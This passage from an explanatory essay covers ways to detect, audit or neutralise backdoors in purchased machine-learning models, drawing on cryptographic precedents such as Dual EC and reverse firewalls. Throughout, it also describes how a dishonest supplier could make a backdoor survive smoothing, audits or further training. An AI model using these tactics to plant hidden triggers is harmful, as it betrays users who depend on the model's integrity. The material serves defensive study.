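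Fine-tuning proofs can be faster in some settings. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proof times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the size of the add-on. At 17 seconds, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days.

Proving how the largest models were trained is still impractical. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate that existing proof methods would multiply the cost of such training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a one-month run on the same computers would take about 40,000 years. They propose proving only randomly chosen steps and comparing these with records made during training and with network traffic that an auditor observes. They expect this to add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and estimate that a working prototype is about three years away. The design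 does not yet cover reinforcement learning or the mixture-of-experts structure of models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.

Trusted hardware is faster. A protected area of a chip runs the training and signs a statement of what it did. But *OVIG* (2026) points out that the statement's reliability depends on the chip's isolation, which attackers can sometimes get around. The buyer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is the same problem Young and Yung raised about Capstone.

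### When the supplier also writes the recipe

These methods help a bank that knows how it wants to train a model and only needs to rent computers. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder to protect a buyer who also relies on the supplier's expertise. Usually the supplier chooses the data, the structure of the network and the training method, so even a perfect proof shows only that she followed her own recipe, which may contain poisoned examples or a signature check.

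*PoTS* (2025) shows that an auditor can greatly reduce the success of backdoor attacks by comparing training steps with the declared data and settings, even when up to 10% of the training data contains triggers. But this method works by exposing departures from what the supplier declared, so it would have found none if the supplier had declared the poisoned data.

Publishing the data helps more. Donaghy and colleagues drew on four public collections containing 332 million documents, so anyone can look for poisoned ones. Under Kaneko's theorem, a defender who finds enough examples of a trigger planted through labels can reconstruct its rule, though finding them among 332 million documents may be the hardest part.

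Zero-knowledge proofs let a supplier keep the data secret, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would also hide the structure of the network. Suppliers will probably want this protection for their trade secrets, but the buyer could then receive a valid proof about a recipe she is not allowed to read.

### Making a suspect generator harmless

Another approach is to assume a backdoor exists and stop it from working. In 2015 Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues studied "immunisers" for random number generators, which process the output before anyone uses it. Hashing Dual EC's output would stop the known attack. But a designer who knows which hash users will apply can build a different generator whose hashed output she can still predict.

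Dodis and colleagues therefore proposed a hash with an extra random key, which the user picks after the designer has fixed the generator. The designer may learn the key later, but too late to design the generator around it. Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015) point out in *Cliptography* that the key must be generated honestly, so a user who doesn't trust her generator must get the key from somewhere else.

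The extra step also has to run. Juniper's second generator, X9.31, would have hidden Dual EC's raw output, but it never ran because of the faulty counter.

Russell and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies every cryptographic program, including the one that generates keys. One of their remedies is to split a key generator into a part that produces random bits and a part that turns those bits into a key, with a public hash in between. The second part makes no random choices, so a tester can compare it with the published specification. The hash breaks up any pattern that the first part planted in its bits. The user still has to trust the tester, the hash function and whatever passes data between the parts. Russell and colleagues describe this as a formal version of the "nothing up my sleeve" tradition.

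Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed reverse firewalls in the same year. A reverse firewall protects the user from her own computer by adding randomness to the messages the computer sends. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the firewall picks a random number r, raises Alice's outgoing message to the power r, and does the same to Bob's reply before it reaches Alice's computer. Alice and Bob still compute the same key, gᵃᵇʳ.

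This stops Young and Yung's attack on Diffie-Hellman. In the earlier example, with p = 23, Alice's device sent 4, and the attacker raised it to the power 6 to get 2, the number the device would use to derive its next exponent. If the firewall picks r = 3, the attacker sees 4³ mod 23 = 18 instead. Raising 18 to the power 6 gives 8, which is useless to him.

The firewall knows none of Alice's secrets, so a compromised firewall cannot break the security of an uncompromised computer. But the method fails if both are compromised and work together, as they might if they came from the same manufacturer. It also works only with some protocols. For example, if Alice's computer signs its message before the firewall changes it, Bob will reject the signature.

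### Adding noise to a model's inputs

Smoothing does something similar for models. The buyer makes several copies of an input, adds a little random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and combines the answers. Suppose a loan program secretly approves any request for an amount ending in 37 cents. The bank could change the cents at random in 101 copies of each request and take the majority answer. Only about one copy in 100 would end in 37 cents, so the other copies would determine the result.

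Goldwasser and colleagues proved that smoothing protects against any backdoor that changes the input by much less than the noise does. They also proved that the smoothed model stays about as accurate as the original if the correct answers change gradually as the input changes. But the buyer has to know roughly how large the backdoor's changes are. If the supplier expects the bank to add noise to the cents, she can design the backdoor to change the thousands of dollars instead. The bank would then need so much noise that its decisions would become unreliable. The supplier can also design a signature check that tolerates some noise.

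Smoothing has another weakness against a dishonest supplier. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the supplier can make the model answer wrongly for every input close to one she cares about. Averaging over those inputs still gives the wrong answer. These inputs are such a small share of the total that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

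### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model on random inputs that may be far from the one that matters. They start with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 45 modulo 100, the user picks a random number, say 60. She asks the program for 27 + 60 and gets 87, then for 45 − 60 and gets 85. She then asks for 87 + 85 and gets 72, the correct sum. She never asks for 27 + 45, so a backdoor triggered by that question has no effect. If the errors are random, all three answers are right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right.

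The same trick works on a model if the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern. For a linear pattern, the buyer picks two random points on a line through the input she cares about, so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted range. The model is therefore probably right at both, and she can calculate the answer she wants from those two answers. If the model gives 5 at x = 1 and 11 at x = 3, the answer at x = 5 should be 17, whatever the model gives there. She repeats this with other points and takes the median of the results.

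This method needs no trusted data or access to the weights, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of inputs. Its main drawback is that extending the line magnifies small errors. For a model that predicts house prices from 1,000 measurements, the basic method guarantees answers within $1,000 only if the original model is accurate to within 5 cents on most houses. A refined version magnifies errors less, but it needs some trusted examples and assumes the noise in the real data is harmless.

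They also cover two other classes:

- **Polynomials.** The method uses more points on the line, but errors can grow enormously. With 1,000 inputs and a polynomial of degree 3, the bound on this growth is roughly 700 billion, ignoring constant factors.
- **"Fourier-heavy" functions.** These are combinations of a limited number of strong yes-or-no patterns, and they include short decision trees. The buyer questions the model to find out which patterns matter, then measures their strength with trusted data. The result is an entire clean model. With 1,000 inputs, the original model may be wrong only about once in a million times, again ignoring constant factors.

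The buyer can test the model's accuracy herself, so the only security assumption is that the real-world answers fit one of these classes. The proofs also require inputs that are spread evenly over the permitted range. Photographs and sentences are not spread this way, and nobody has shown that a language model's correct answers follow such a simple pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models, but for now the buyer of a language model cannot use it.

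### Further training

Many buyers train a downloaded model further for their own purposes, which may damage a backdoor by accident but is not designed to remove one. Gradient descent only reduces the error on the buyer's own examples. If she doesn't know the trigger, she has no examples of it, so that error does not measure how the model behaves when someone uses the trigger.

A dishonest supplier can use the majority-vote network described earlier to prevent the buyer's later training from damaging the backdoor, even by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the supplier can quickly convert any network into this form, and that the backdoor then survives whatever error the buyer trains the network to reduce. The conversion adds one layer and increases the network's size by only a constant factor. The theorem covers only training by gradient descent, so a buyer might still destroy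 the backdoor by adding random noise to all the weights, though this could also ruin the model.

The random-feature backdoor has no such guarantee, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a version of it could survive further training. The backdoor depends on every g·k being close to a whole number plus a half. If the buyer uses ordinary training to update the random lists as well as the output weights, these values might shift by 0.01, which would barely affect the backdoor, or by 0.25, which would break it.

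Further training can even strengthen a planted behaviour, as reinforcement learning did in Zhang's experiments. A buyer can replace the supplier's weights by training a new model on data she trusts, starting from her own random numbers, but then she has to pay for the work she wanted the supplier to do.
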